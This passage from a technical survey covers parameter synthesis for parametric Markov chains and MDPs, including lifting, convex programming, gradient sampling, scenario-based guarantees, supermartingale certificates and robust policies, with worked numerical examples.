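The lifted MDP has the same structure for every box, so Storm builds it once and changes only the probabilities. Before classifying a box, Storm uses the fast numerical result as the starting point for an exact calculation with fractions, to avoid errors from rounding or from stopping value iteration too early.

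### When splitting never ends

Splitting a box until it is proved accepting takes longer as the threshold approaches the true maximum. In the running example, the maximum is 0.175. With the best possible cuts in $p$, lifting needs 4 boxes to prove that the maximum is below 0.2, 35 for 0.176, and 409 for 0.17501. Close to the maximum, reducing the margin by a factor of 100 multiplies the number of boxes by roughly ten.

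Heck and colleagues measured a steeper rise. For Herman's protocol with nine processes and $p$ in $[10^{-6},1-10^{-6}]$, generalized lifting without the big-step transformation checked 67 boxes at a margin of 10%, 365 at 1%, 13,101 at 0.01% and 52,227 at 0.001%. For a maze with 15 parameters in the same range, it checked 1,297 boxes at 10%, 33,937 at 1% and 5,919,249 at 0.01%, and ran out of memory at 0.001%.

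If the threshold equals the maximum, the procedure may never finish. The requirement "at most 0.175" holds throughout the example box, but every box that contains the point $p=0.5$, $q=0.7$ and more than one value of $p$ has an upper bound above 0.175. Cutting at $p=0.5$ does not help, because the box with $p\in[0.5,b]$ that contains this point has an upper bound of at least $b\cdot0.5\cdot0.7$, which exceeds 0.175 for every $b>0.5$. Sampling cannot end the search either, because there is no violation to find. An exact SMT solver can prove the requirement, and so can lifting after the big-step transformation, which makes the bound exact.

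Bisection in $p$ can still reach a coverage target below 100%, because the undecided boxes shrink towards $p=0.5$. After ten rounds, they cover about 8% of the area, and every two further rounds roughly halve this share.

Junges and colleagues note that the basic loop finishes without a remainder only if the good and bad valuations each form a finite union of boxes. The threshold for "below 0.15" is a curve, so the loop always leaves a remainder, even with an exact solver.

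## Searching and sampling single valuations

Proving that a specification holds throughout a box becomes impractical beyond about 15 parameters, but not every user needs a map of the whole parameter space. A designer who can set the parameters needs only one valuation that satisfies the specification, which an ordinary model-checking run can confirm. A user who knows how the parameters vary in practice may accept a statement about most valuations instead of all. Both tasks are feasible for models with hundreds of parameters or more.

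### Guessing and checking

The simplest way to look for a good valuation is to treat the model checker as a black box. Particle swarm optimisation, for example, keeps a set of candidate valuations and moves each one partly towards the best valuation on its own path so far and partly towards the best in the whole set. Testing a candidate takes an ordinary run of the model checker, so the method can handle models with millions of states. *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) reports that such methods perform much worse with more than about ten parameters, because they ignore the model's structure. Exact constraint solving uses all of the model's structure but, as described earlier, rarely finishes.

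### Solving a series of easier problems

A compromise is to write the search as an optimisation problem and solve simplified versions of it. For the running example with "below 0.13", the problem is to minimise $z_0$ subject to

$$z_2\ge q,\qquad z_1\ge(1-p)\,z_2,\qquad z_0\ge p\,z_1,$$

with $p$ in $[0.3,0.6]$ and $q$ in $[0.6,0.7]$. Inequalities are enough because minimising $z_0$ pushes it down to the true probability. As in the exact encoding, a pMDP has one constraint for each action, so the solution holds for all policies. If the transition probabilities are linear in the parameters, as in almost all benchmarks, no term multiplies more than two unknowns. This makes the problem a quadratically constrained program. It is non-convex, which means that a point between two solutions need not be a solution, and such problems are hard in general.

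Sequential convex programming replaces each product with a linear approximation around the current values $\hat p$ and $\hat z_1$:

$$p\,z_1\ \approx\ \hat p\,\hat z_1+\hat z_1\,(p-\hat p)+\hat p\,(z_1-\hat z_1).$$

The result is a linear program, which solvers can handle quickly even with very many variables. The error is $(p-\hat p)(z_1-\hat z_1)$, so the approximation is accurate only near the current values. The method therefore restricts each step to a trust region, for instance by letting each variable change by a factor of at most 1.25.

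The search starts at the centre of the box, $p=0.45$ and $q=0.65$, where the probability is 0.161. The first linear program moves to $p=0.36$, $q=0.6$ and predicts a probability of 0.143, while the true value is 0.138. The second moves to $p=0.3$, where the true value is 0.126, so the search has found a solution.

In the first step, no point of the trust region meets the threshold, so a linear program with the hard constraint $z_0\le0.13$ would have no solution. The method therefore adds a penalty variable $k_s\ge0$ to the left side of each constraint and $\tau\sum_s k_s$ to the objective. With a large constant $\tau$, the solver violates the constraints as little as possible and still moves in a useful direction.

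The linear program can also predict an improvement when the probability actually falls. Suppose we want to maximise the probability and start from $p=0.45$, $q=0.7$, where it is 0.1733. The linear program moves to $p=0.56$ and predicts 0.181, but the true value there is 0.1725. Cubuktepe and colleagues therefore run a model checker on every candidate. If the probability has improved, the next step starts from the new parameter values and the probabilities computed by the model checker. Otherwise, the method shrinks the trust region and solves the linear program again. In this example, a trust-region factor of 1.1 gives $p=0.495$, where the probability is 0.17498.

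Another approximation, the convex-concave procedure, splits each product into a convex and a concave part, for example

$$p\,z_1=\tfrac14(p+z_1)^2-\tfrac14(p-z_1)^2.$$

It keeps the first part and replaces the second with its tangent. The tangent of a concave function never lies below the function, so the new constraint is stricter than the original. A solution in which all penalty variables are zero is therefore valid for the original problem. The penalties may stay positive even though the parameter values already meet the specification, so here too model checking after each step can end the search early.

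*Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (2017) handled models with up to 100,000 states, and *Synthesis in pMDPs* (2018) applied the convex-concave procedure. Adding the model-checking step made both approaches several orders of magnitude faster. Cubuktepe and colleagues solved problems with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters. In one of these problems, a satellite must avoid collisions with probability 0.995 by switching between 36 trajectories. The parameters are the probabilities with which its controller picks each action. Jansen and colleagues report that the search took about 20 seconds for a controller without memory and five minutes for one with memory, whose model has 288,000 states.

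### Following the gradient

Gradient descent needs only the derivative of the probability with respect to each parameter. Write the equations of a pMC as $x=Ax+b$, where $A$ contains the transition probabilities between the intermediate states and $b$ the probabilities of moving directly to the goal. Differentiating both sides with respect to one parameter gives

$$\partial x=A\,\partial x+(\partial A)\,x+\partial b.$$

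This is a linear system for $\partial x$ with the same matrix as the original equations. Heck and co-authors used it in 2022 to compute exact gradients without the solution function. At the centre of the example box, the derivative is 0.065 with respect to $p$ and 0.2475 with respect to $q$. Jansen and colleagues note that gradient descent works especially well if the probability is monotone in some parameters, because the search then moves toward the correct end of their intervals without requiring a proof of monotonicity.

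For very large chains, even storing the matrix is a problem. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, estimate the gradient from simulated runs instead. The derivative of a path's probability is that probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If $r(\pi)$ is the reward at the end of a path $\pi$, then

$$\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[r(\pi)\sum_i\partial\log\mathcal{P}(s_i,s_{i+1})\Bigr].$$

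The program simulates a run, adds up one term per step and multiplies the sum by the final reward. It then averages these products over many runs. For reachability, the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In the running example, each run that reaches the goal contributes $1/p-1/(1-p)$, or 0.404 at the centre, to the average for the derivative with respect to $p$. About 16.1% of runs reach the goal, so the average is 0.065, as before. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.005.

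The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true gradient, if runs end with probability 1, their expected length is bounded, and every transition with probability zero also has derivative zero. The last condition excludes $p=0$ for a transition labelled $p$. Stopping an iterative equation solver after a fixed number of rounds is also fast, but it ignores long paths and so introduces a systematic error.

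The tests used randomly generated sparse chains whose transition probabilities are each linear in a single parameter. With 100,000 simulated runs, the estimate differed from the exact gradient by an average of 5% of the gradient's length. For chains with about 260,000 states and 100 parameters, a direct solver needed over 200 seconds to compute one gradient. The sampling method took far less time, and its error with a million runs was 1.3%.

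Gall and colleagues also gave each method 100 seconds to optimise 100 chains with 5,000 states and 100 parameters. The sampling method improved the reward much more than the exact solvers, which completed only a few steps in that time. Using 10 or 100 runs per step improved the reward fastest at first, but using more runs brought the search closer to the optimum. Several standard optimisers failed because they moved parameters out of their valid ranges, so the main comparison used variants that project the parameters back into those ranges.

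These results are promising, but the chains were synthetic, and the times exclude the exact evaluation of the reward after each update. A user who wants a confirmed solution still has to solve the equations at least once. Rare goals would also be harder, because if only one run in a million reaches the goal, nearly every run contributes zero to the estimate. Another strength of the method is that it doesn't need a finite state space. On two small models with continuous states, it converged to the known optimum.

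### When a search fails

A failed search does not prove that a requirement is infeasible. Suppose gradient descent searches for a probability below 0.13 in the running example, starting from $p=0.55$. The probability falls as $p$ rises from there, so the search ends at $p=0.6$, $q=0.6$, where the probability is 0.144 and no small step lowers it. But the requirement is feasible, because with $q=0.6$, every $p$ from 0.3 to about 0.317 satisfies it. Sequential convex programming can get stuck at the same corner.

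Restarting from random points helps here because every start with $p<0.5$ leads to the solution, but in a larger model the starting points that lead to a solution may be a tiny part of the space. Showing that no solution exists requires using lifting or an SMT solver to prove that the whole box is rejecting.

### Guarantees from random valuations

Sampling becomes more informative if the parameters have a probability distribution. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drone that carries a payload across a valley. Each day's weather determines the parameters, and there may be rare storms in which no policy satisfies the specification. Because the specification may then not hold for every valuation, the paper considers the probability that it holds for a randomly drawn one. The distribution may be unknown,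 as long as independent samples are available, for instance from weather records.

Their method is based on the scenario approach, a technique from optimisation that replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. Draw $N$ valuations, model-check each, and let $\lambda^*$ be the largest probability found. Then, with confidence $\beta$, a new valuation has a probability of at most $\lambda^*$ in at least a share

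$$(1-\beta)^{1/N}$$

of cases. To see why, take the level that a share $\theta$ of all valuations do not exceed. The chance that all $N$ samples stay within this level is $\theta^N$. If we choose $\theta$ so that $\theta^N=1-\beta$, then with probability $\beta$ at least one sample lies above the level, and $\lambda^*$ therefore covers at least the share $\theta$.

With 10 samples and 90% confidence, the guaranteed share is 79.4%, and with 100 samples it is 97.7%. Guaranteeing 99% of valuations with 99% confidence takes 459 samples, and raising the confidence to 99.9999% increases the total to only 1,375. The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of states or parameters, although each model-checking run takes longer on a larger model.

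If the threshold is fixed in advance, some samples may violate it. For $k<N$ violations, Badings and colleagues prove that the satisfying share is at least $t$ with confidence $\beta$, where $t$ solves

$$\frac{1-\beta}{N}=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}(1-t)^i\,t^{N-i}.$$

With 10 samples, two violations and 90% confidence, $t$ is 0.388, which is safe but loose. If the threshold is chosen before sampling, the number of violations has a binomial distribution, and the textbook bound, which uses the same equation without dividing by $N$, gives 0.55.

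The drone model has 900 parameters and about 10,000 states, and the requirement is to reach the target safely with probability at least 0.9. Based on 5,000 samples from a uniform distribution over weather conditions, the drone can meet this requirement on at least 90.5% of days, with 99.99% confidence. The computation took 9.5 minutes. A second bound, for the negated requirement, shows with the same confidence that the drone fails on at least 5.3% of days.

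The policy may differ from day to day, because the model assumes the operator knows the weather before the flight. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) instead uses samples to find policies with such guarantees. Learning policies from sampled environments and inferring a parameter region from observed transitions are separate problems.

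### 99% of valuations is not 99% coverage

A statistical guarantee for 99% of valuations can hold even when some valuations violate the requirement. In the running example, about 0.24% of the box's area violates the requirement "below 0.1745", so all 459 samples drawn uniformly from the box satisfy it about one time in three. The conclusion that at least 99% of valuations satisfy the requirement is then correct, but it does not reveal the violation at $p=0.5$, $q=0.7$, where the probability is 0.175.

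Unlike the sampling result, a partition into boxes shows where the bad valuations are. The boxes $[0.3,0.6]\times[0.6,0.697]$, $[0.3,0.47]\times[0.697,0.7]$ and $[0.53,0.6]\times[0.697,0.7]$ are all accepting and cover 99.4% of the area, with no confidence level attached. All the violations lie in the remaining box, $[0.47,0.53]\times[0.697,0.7]$, which a designer can avoid.

Coverage counts both accepting and rejecting boxes, so it can be 99% even if every valuation is bad, whereas the statistical share counts only good valuations. That share also depends on the sampling distribution. If real systems cluster around $p=0.5$, $q=0.7$, a guarantee from uniform samples may not apply to them.

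Lifting and sampling can give similar totals. For the circuit of unreliable gates with 35,112 states, lifting with a coverage target of 95% proved that 21.8% of the parameter space satisfies the specification and 73.3% violates it. Badings and colleagues drew 25,000 uniform samples in under two minutes and obtained lower bounds of 23.5% and 73.2%, each with 99.99% confidence. Sampling is the only practical choice for the drone model, which has 900 parameters.

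### Fitting a polynomial

Chi and colleagues use the scenario approach to approximate the probability as a function of the parameters. They choose a polynomial with unknown coefficients $c$, model-check random valuations $v_1,\dots,v_\ell$, and minimise the margin $\lambda$ subject to

$$-\lambda\ \le\ f(v_i)-\tilde f_c(v_i)\ \le\ \lambda\qquad\text{for every sample }v_i.$$

Here $f(v_i)$ is a known number and the polynomial $\tilde f_c$ is linear in its coefficients, so this is a linear program, however complicated $f$ may be. With confidence $\beta$, the error exceeds $\lambda$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the valuations if

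$$\ell\ \ge\ \frac2\varepsilon\Bigl(\ln\frac1{1-\beta}+m\Bigr),$$

where $m$ is the number of coefficients plus one.

For the cloud service, a linear approximation of the highest recovery probability has three coefficients. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence it needs 280 samples, and the result is

$$\tilde f(p,q)=-0.323+0.912\,p+0.352\,q$$

with a margin of 0.082. At $(0.7,0.4)$ it gives 0.456, while the true value is 0.397. A quadratic polynomial needs 400 samples and halves the margin to about 0.040, even though it has to smooth over the kink where the best policy changes.

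This bound depends on the number of parameters, unlike the simpler one. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 99% confidence, a quadratic polynomial needs about 14,000 samples with 10 parameters and about a million with 100.

The approximation can also help find counterexamples. The linear function fitted to the repair policy is largest at the corner $(0.9,0.8)$. Model-checking that valuation gives 0.859, which refutes "below 0.6" with certainty. If the model is a black box, simulation can replace the model checker, but the simulation error adds to the margin and to the share of exceptions.

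### Dividing the space to find an optimum

DIRECT, the optimisation method that divides rectangles, tests the centre $c_k$ of each box and records the distance $d_k$ from the centre to a corner. When maximising, it splits a box $r$ if some number $\tilde L>0$ satisfies

$$f(c_r)+\tilde L\,d_r\ \ge\ f(c_k)+\tilde L\,d_k\qquad\text{for every box }k,$$

and if the left side also promises a noticeable improvement on the best value so far. A small $\tilde L$ favours boxes with good centres, and a large $\tilde L$ favours big, unexplored boxes. Each split cuts a longest side into thirds, so the old centre remains the centre of the middle part.

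For the cloud service, the search first tests $(0.55,0.5)$, where the recovery probability is 0.324. Splitting the range of $p$ adds centres at $p\approx0.317$ and $p\approx0.783$, where the probabilities are 0.167 and 0.565. The search then continues in the box centred at $p\approx0.783$.

A guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that $f$ never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two valuations. The optimum $v^*$ lies in some box, so the best tested valuation $\hat v$ satisfies

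$$|f(v^*)-f(\hat v)|\ \le\ L\cdot\max_k d_k.$$

In the running example, $L=0.35$ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Dividing the box into 27 squares of side $1/30$ gives $d_k\approx0.0236$, so the gap is at most 0.0083. The highest probability at any centre is 0.1706, so the maximum over the whole box is below 0.179. Thus 27 ordinary model-checking runs are enough to prove that the probability stays below 0.2 throughout the box. However, DIRECT splits the box unevenly, and the bound stays weak if even one large sub-box is never split.

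Finding a valid $L$ is the hard part. The steepest slope between tested points can only underestimate it. Chi and colleagues state that, for pMCs with linear transition probabilities, $L$ is at most the number of states times the largest derivative of a transition probability. This bound can be too small for chains with loops. Suppose a state moves to the goal with probability $x$, fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays put. The probability of reaching the goal is $x/(x+0.001)$, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 between $x=0.001$ and $x=0.002$. The slope is about 167, but the formula gives a bound of 3. Since the chain can return to the same state many times, a sound bound must also account for the expected number of visits.

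DIRECT can also search the fitted polynomial, which is much faster to evaluate than the model. If the polynomial's error is at most $\lambda$ at both the true optimum and the valuation found, the gap is at most $L\cdot\max_k d_k+2\lambda$, where $L$ is now the polynomial's Lipschitz constant. The statistical guarantee does not ensure this error bound, because neither point is drawn at random.

Chi and colleagues compared DIRECT with their sampling method, restricted to fitting a constant, on 2,997 benchmarks with a ten-minute limit. Sampling finished on 1,979, standard DIRECT on 1,380 and its best variant on 1,516. On the 1,339 benchmarks that both sampling and standard DIRECT solved, DIRECT found a better value in 1,127 cases and a worse one in 59. Most of the improvements were small, and only 74 exceeded the margin $\lambda$. The true optima are unknown, so the experiment does not test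 the gap bound.

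## Continuous time, infinite state spaces and discrete design choices

The methods so far assume finitely many states, discrete time, and parameters that range over intervals. Boxes remain useful without these assumptions, but each box has to be checked differently.

### Rates instead of probabilities

In a continuous-time Markov chain, each transition has a rate instead of a probability. If the rates out of a state add up to $E$, the chain leaves that state within time $t$ with probability $1-e^{-Et}$, and it takes a transition of rate $r$ with probability $r/E$. Reachability without a deadline depends only on the quotients $r/E$, so a chain with parametric rates can be treated as an ordinary pMC. If there is a deadline, the probability of meeting it also depends on the exit rates $E$.

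Much of the early work on such deadlines concerned biochemistry. A state records how many molecules of each kind are present, and each reaction is a transition. Under mass-action kinetics, a common model, the rate of a reaction is a constant multiplied by the amounts of the reacting molecules. *On Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems by Probabilistic Model Checking* (Brim, Češka and colleagues, 2013) explains that these constants may be unknown or imprecisely measured, and may also differ between the cells of a population.

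*Precise Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Biochemical Systems* (Češka, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with one kind of molecule. New molecules appear at an unknown rate $k_1$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and each molecule decays at rate 0.01. There are 15 molecules at the start and never more than 40. The probability of having between 15 and 20 molecules at time 1,000 must be at least 0.4. By then the number of molecules nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $100k_1$, so the requirement holds for $k_1$ between about 0.142 and 0.210.

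The standard way to compute such probabilities is uniformisation, which replaces continuous time with the ticks of a random clock. The clock's rate $q$ is at least as high as every exit rate, and at each tick the chain either moves or stays where it is. If $P$ is the matrix of one-tick probabilities and $\pi_0$ the initial distribution, the distribution at time $t$ is

$$\pi_t=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}e^{-qt}\frac{(qt)^i}{i!}\;\pi_0P^i,$$

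where the factor before $\pi_0P^i$ is the probability of exactly $i$ ticks by time $t$.

With parametric rates, every tick can raise the degree of the polynomials. In the example, the clock ticks about 700 times by time 1,000, so the result has a degree of several hundred with only one parameter. Brim and colleagues therefore compute bounds tick by tick. To find an upper bound on the probability of being in a state after the next tick, they start from the previous upper bounds and choose the parameter values in the box that maximize the new one. Under mass-action kinetics, they only need to try the ends of the intervals. As in lifting, a parameter may take different values at different states, but it may also take different values at different ticks. The bounds are therefore safe but can be loose, and splitting the box tightens them.

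Češka and colleagues use these bounds to repeatedly divide and check the parameter space until at most a chosen share of its volume is undecided. Earlier work on parametric rates solved the problem only approximately, and only for reaching a goal by a deadline. The newer method also handles rewards and nested formulas. With nested formulas, the probability can jump as a parameter changes. Brim and colleagues point out that testing a grid of valuations and interpolating between them can miss such a jump, whereas bounds over a box always include it.

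They define robustness as an average over all parameter values, weighted by how likely each value is. They use the bounds for each box to compute guaranteed bounds on this average.

### Markov automata with deadlines

A Markov automaton waits for a random time in some states, as a continuous-time chain does, and in others it moves immediately after a policy picks an action. In June 2026, van de Glind and colleagues introduced a parametric version and a method for checking whether the probability of reaching a goal by a deadline $t$ is high or low enough. The method converts the automaton into a pMDP and then applies lifting.

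The conversion starts by dividing time into slices of length $\delta$. A waiting state with exit rate $\lambda$ is left within one slice with probability $1-e^{-\lambda\delta}$, and the pMDP allows only one such move per slice. The real system may make two, so the pMDP slightly underestimates the probability of reaching the goal in time. If $\lambda$ is the highest exit rate anywhere in the box, the error is at most

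$$\varepsilon_\delta=1-e^{-\lambda t}(1+\lambda\delta)^{t/\delta}.$$

This is the probability that a random clock with rate $\lambda$ ticks at least twice in some slice before the deadline.

Immediate moves must not use up a time slice, so the method eliminates the states where they occur and attaches the moves to the preceding waiting state. The deadline then becomes a limit of $t/\delta$ steps. Each new action represents a combination of old ones, so the number of actions can grow exponentially, but sequences of immediate moves are usually short.

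Eliminating states can also move the extremes away from the corners of the box, where lifting searches for them, as happens with the combined step $p(1-p)$ in the running example. Van de Glind and colleagues therefore require that the states in such a sequence share no parameters, and that rates and immediate probabilities use different parameters. Renaming some occurrences of a parameter can make any model meet these conditions, but each new name adds a dimension to the box. None of the published models they found causes difficulties here.

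The exponential $e^{-\lambda\delta}$ is another obstacle, because existing tools accept only polynomials and their quotients. The method replaces it with polynomial bounds:

$$1-x\ \le\ e^{-x}\ \le\ 1-x+\tfrac{x^2}{2}.$$

The exponential is the probability of staying in a state for a whole slice. Replacing it with its upper bound gives a model that reaches the goal too rarely, and lifting this model produces a lower bound on the true probability. Using the lower bound on the exponential instead gives a model that leaves states too quickly, and lifting that model and adding $\varepsilon_\delta$ produces an upper bound on the true probability.

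Suppose a component fails after two stages of wear, each with the same rate $r$ in $[1,1.2]$, and the deadline is 1. The probability of failure by then is $1-e^{-r}(1+r)$, which ranges from 0.264 to 0.337. With $\delta=0.1$, the method gives bounds of 0.245 and 0.406, so it cannot prove that the probability is below 0.35. Splitting the box doesn't help, because every box that contains $r=1.2$ has the same upper bound. With $\delta=0.01$, the bounds are 0.262 and 0.345, which is enough to prove that the probability is below 0.35.

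The error from lifting shrinks with the box, but $\varepsilon_\delta$ does not, so the tool needs a rule for when to shorten the slices. It shortens them when the lifted upper bound without $\varepsilon_\delta$ meets the threshold but the lower bound plus $\varepsilon_\delta$ exceeds it.

Shorter slices take more computation. For a small error, the number of slices is about $(\lambda t)^2/(2\varepsilon_\delta)$, so a tenfold increase in the highest rate requires about 100 times as many slices. Measured times are consistent with this. On a model called erlang, checking one box with an error of 0.001 took 0.12 seconds for a rate in $[1,2]$ and 12.5 seconds for a rate in $[19,20]$. Reducing the error to 0.0001 raised the second time to 124 seconds.

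The table shows how much of the parameter space stayed undecided after 15 minutes, or the running time if the tool reached its 99.99% coverage target. In the last column, each box needs only one suitable policy.

| Automaton | States | Parameters | All policies must meet the threshold | Some policy must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erlang | 187 | 1 | done in 0.03 s | done in 336 s |
| jobs | 117 | 2 | done in 0.3 s | 0.7% |
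| stream | 176 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| polling | 990 | 2 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| flexible manufacturing | 1,675 | 2 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| readers–writers | 842 | 2 | 35.2% | 35.2% |

The two fastest runs were easy because the entire parameter space is rejecting. These are small models with at most two parameters, so the method scales far less well than lifting for discrete time. Van de Glind and colleagues identify time slicing as the main source of error and computation.

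For chains without choices, uniformisation is clearly better. PRISM-PSY, a tool for continuous-time chains that needs no slices, covered 99.9% of the space in 67 seconds for a manufacturing model with 4,600 states and in 20 seconds for a polling model with 6,912 states. The new method covered 73.4% and 89.1% of the two spaces, respectively, in 15 minutes. However, PRISM-PSY requires each parametric rate to be a constant times a single parameter, so it could not handle a third model, in which the transition probabilities are parametric and the exit rates are fixed.

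### Certificates for infinite state spaces

If the state includes a real number, such as a robot's position, there are infinitely many states, so solving an equation for each is impossible. In September 2026, Mallik and Žikelić proposed proving bounds with supermartingales instead. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value after the next step is never higher than its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair or losing game. If such a quantity is never negative and starts at 1 or below, the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 1/10. Otherwise, a gambler who stopped at 10 would, on average, end with more money than they started with.

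To prove that a system avoids all unsafe states with probability at least $p$, it is enough to find a function $V$ of the state, called a certificate, with these properties:

- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at most 1 at every initial state.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state.
- As long as $V$ is at most $1/(1-p)$, its expected value does not rise in the next step.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $1-p$. To prove instead that the system reaches a target with probability at least $p$, one drops the third condition and requires $V$ to fall by at least a fixed amount on average in each step before the target. Since $V$ cannot fall forever without becoming negative, either the system reaches the target or $V$ rises above $1/(1-p)$, which $V$ does with probability at most $1-p$.

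Mallik and Žikelić add the parameters to the state as variables that never change. A single function $V(s,u)$ of the state $s$ and the valuation $u$ can then cover a whole box, and existing supermartingale theory applies unchanged.

Their test model is a random walk that starts at a position between 2 and 3. In each step, the policy chooses a push $a$ between 0 and 0.6, and the position changes by

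$$a+u_1+u_2X,$$

where $X$ is a random number spread evenly over $[-0.75,0.25]$. The walk stops once it leaves $[0,100]$. Both parameters range over $[-1,1]$, and some policy should reach a position of at least 90 with probability at least 0.9.

When $u_1$ is in $[0.25,0.5]$, $u_2=1$ and $a=0.6$, every step goes up by at least 0.1, and by at least 0.6 on average. The function $V=(150-s)/148$ is therefore a certificate, since it is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, and falls by at least 0.004 per step on average until the walk reaches 90. For this box, the tool found $V=0.5u_1-3.5\cdot10^{-14}s$, which works for the same reason.

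To find certificates automatically, the algorithm starts with a polynomial whose coefficients are unknown, such as $V=\alpha_1s+\alpha_2u_1+\alpha_3u_2+\alpha_4$. It does the same for the policy and for a set that contains all reachable states. The conditions on $V$ then become polynomial inequalities that must hold for all states and parameter values in a given set. Theorems from algebra reduce this problem to finding multipliers that prove each inequality. For example, $2s-3$ is positive for all $s\ge2$ because it equals $2(s-2)+1$. An SMT solver searches for the coefficients and multipliers together.

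The solution includes the coefficients of the policy, so the method also outputs a policy written as a formula in the state and the parameters. An operator who later learns the parameter values can substitute them into the formula to get an ordinary policy. In the example, the formula is $a=0.6$. Mallik and Žikelić know of no earlier algorithm for pMDPs that produces such formulas.

The algorithm first tries to prove each box accepting, then rejecting. Proving a box rejecting requires a safety certificate that holds for every action, which shows that the walk stays below 90 with probability at least 0.1 under every policy. If both attempts fail, the algorithm halves the box along its longest side. It stops when the undecided share of the parameter space falls below a chosen limit. The table shows running times with two SMT solvers, where a dash means more than 15 minutes.

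| Parameters that vary | Undecided share allowed | Z3 | MathSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_2$ only, with $u_1=0$ | 20% | – | 60 s |
| $u_2$ only, with $u_1=0$ | 12.5% | – | – |
| $u_1$ only, with $u_2=1$ | 20% | 74 s | 118 s |
| $u_1$ only, with $u_2=1$ | 12.5% | 83 s | 154 s |
| both | 20% | – | 122 s |
| both | 12.5% | – | 177 s |

These coverage figures are unreliable because the tool appears to classify some accepting boxes as rejecting. The paper's example of a rejecting box has $u_1$ in $[-0.25,-0.125]$ and $u_2=1$. But with $a=0.6$, the walk in this box rises by at least 0.1 per step on average and reaches 90 with probability above 99%. The printed certificate should satisfy the fourth condition throughout the box for all pushes up to 0.6, but it does so only for pushes up to 0.375.

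The test with $u_1=0$ has the same problem. With $a=0.6$, the average step is at least 0.35 for every $u_2$, so no box should be rejecting, but the solvers reported proofs that some were. The error seems to be in the implementation or in how the paper reports the tests, since the conditions are sound.

### Design options as parameters

Some unknowns are choices between designs, such as whether a device has a certain feature. A parameter $x$ that can only be 0 or 1 can represent this choice, because a transition with probability $x$ exists in one design and a transition with probability $1-x$ exists in the other. With $n$ such parameters, a single pMC can encode $2^n$ chains. In the simplest encoding, the first few steps determine which chain is used, but the pMC can be exponentially smaller if the designs share parts.

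Heck and colleagues check such families with interval-based lifting, which allows transitions to have probability 0, and they combine binary parameters with continuous ones. Until a binary parameter is fixed, it can take any value in $[0,1]$ in the interval chain, so the bounds cover both options. If the bounds are too loose, the algorithm splits the box into one part where the parameter is 0 and one where it is 1.

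In the earlier commuter example, $p$ could stand for a decision to buy a bus pass ($p=0$) or a bicycle ($p=1$). With the big-step transformation, a single check can prove that the commuter is on time with probability at least 0.4 under both options, which would otherwise have to be checked separately.

Heck and colleagues tested the approach on a model of power management. Sixteen binary parameters determine the structure of the controller, which gives 65,536 possible designs. Two continuous parameters are the probabilities of starting and continuing to send packets, with ranges $[0.4,0.6]$ and $[0.7,0.9]$. The task was to prove a bound that differs by only $10^{-5}$ from the best value found by gradient descent.

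The algorithm proved the bound for all designs in 0.62 seconds, using 128 subregions. Checking each design separately took 698.51 seconds, over 1,100 times as long. Of the 128 subregions, 90 covered several designs, and the average subregion covered at least 512.

This is a single test, and the bound holds for every design. The method saves time when many designs satisfy the requirement for the same reason, because most binary parameters can then be left unfixed. If designs that satisfy the requirement were thoroughly mixed with designs that violate it, the algorithm would have to fix nearly all 16 parameters in most subregions and could need about as many checks as enumeration.

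## One policy for every parameter value

In the angelic reading, a box is accepting if every valuation in it has some policy that meets the threshold. A controller that cannot observe the valuation needs more than this. It needs a robust policy, one policy that meets the threshold at all valuations in the box:

$$\exists\sigma\ \ \forall v\in R:\ \mathcal{M}[v]^\sigma\models\varphi.$$

Suppose a controller has one attempt at a task. Action $a$ succeeds with probability $x$ and action $b$ with probability $1-x$, where $x$ ranges over $[0.2,0.8]$. At every valuation, at least one action succeeds with probability 0.5 or more. But $a$ succeeds with probability only 0.2 at $x=0.2$, as does $b$ at $x=0.8$, so neither action alone guarantees more than 0.2. Tossing a fair coin to choose the action guarantees 0.5, since $0.5x+0.5(1-x)=0.5$ for every $x$.

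Here a randomised policy has the same worst-case success probability as a controller that knows $x$. This follows from the minimax theorem from game theory, which applies because both success probabilities are linear in $x$. For the earlier sender, whose channels deliver with probability $x$ and $1-x^2$, it is again best to choose each channel with a fixed probability of one half. But this guarantees a success probability of only 0.545, compared with 0.618 for a sender that knows $x$.

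In practice, the order of the quantifiers often makes no difference. Arming, Bartocci and colleagues (2018) observe in *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* that in many pMDP benchmarks, including Zeroconf and the file-transfer protocol, one policy is optimal at every valuation. The shared coin is an exception.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP is an MDP whose transition function $P$ is unknown but lies in a given uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. Its robust value is the best probability that a policy can guarantee:

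$$V^*=\sup_{\sigma}\ \inf_{P\in\,\mathcal{U}}\ \Pr\nolimits_P^{\sigma}(\lozenge T).$$

A pMDP with a box of valuations is a special case of a robust MDP, in which the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains one transition function for each valuation. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) describes a robust MDP as a game between the controller and an opponent, called nature, that picks the transition probabilities.

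The game is easiest to solve if the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that nature picks a distribution for each state and action independently. If $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions allowed for action $a$ in state $s$, the robust value satisfies the robust Bellman equation

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{\mu\in\,\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,V(s'),$$

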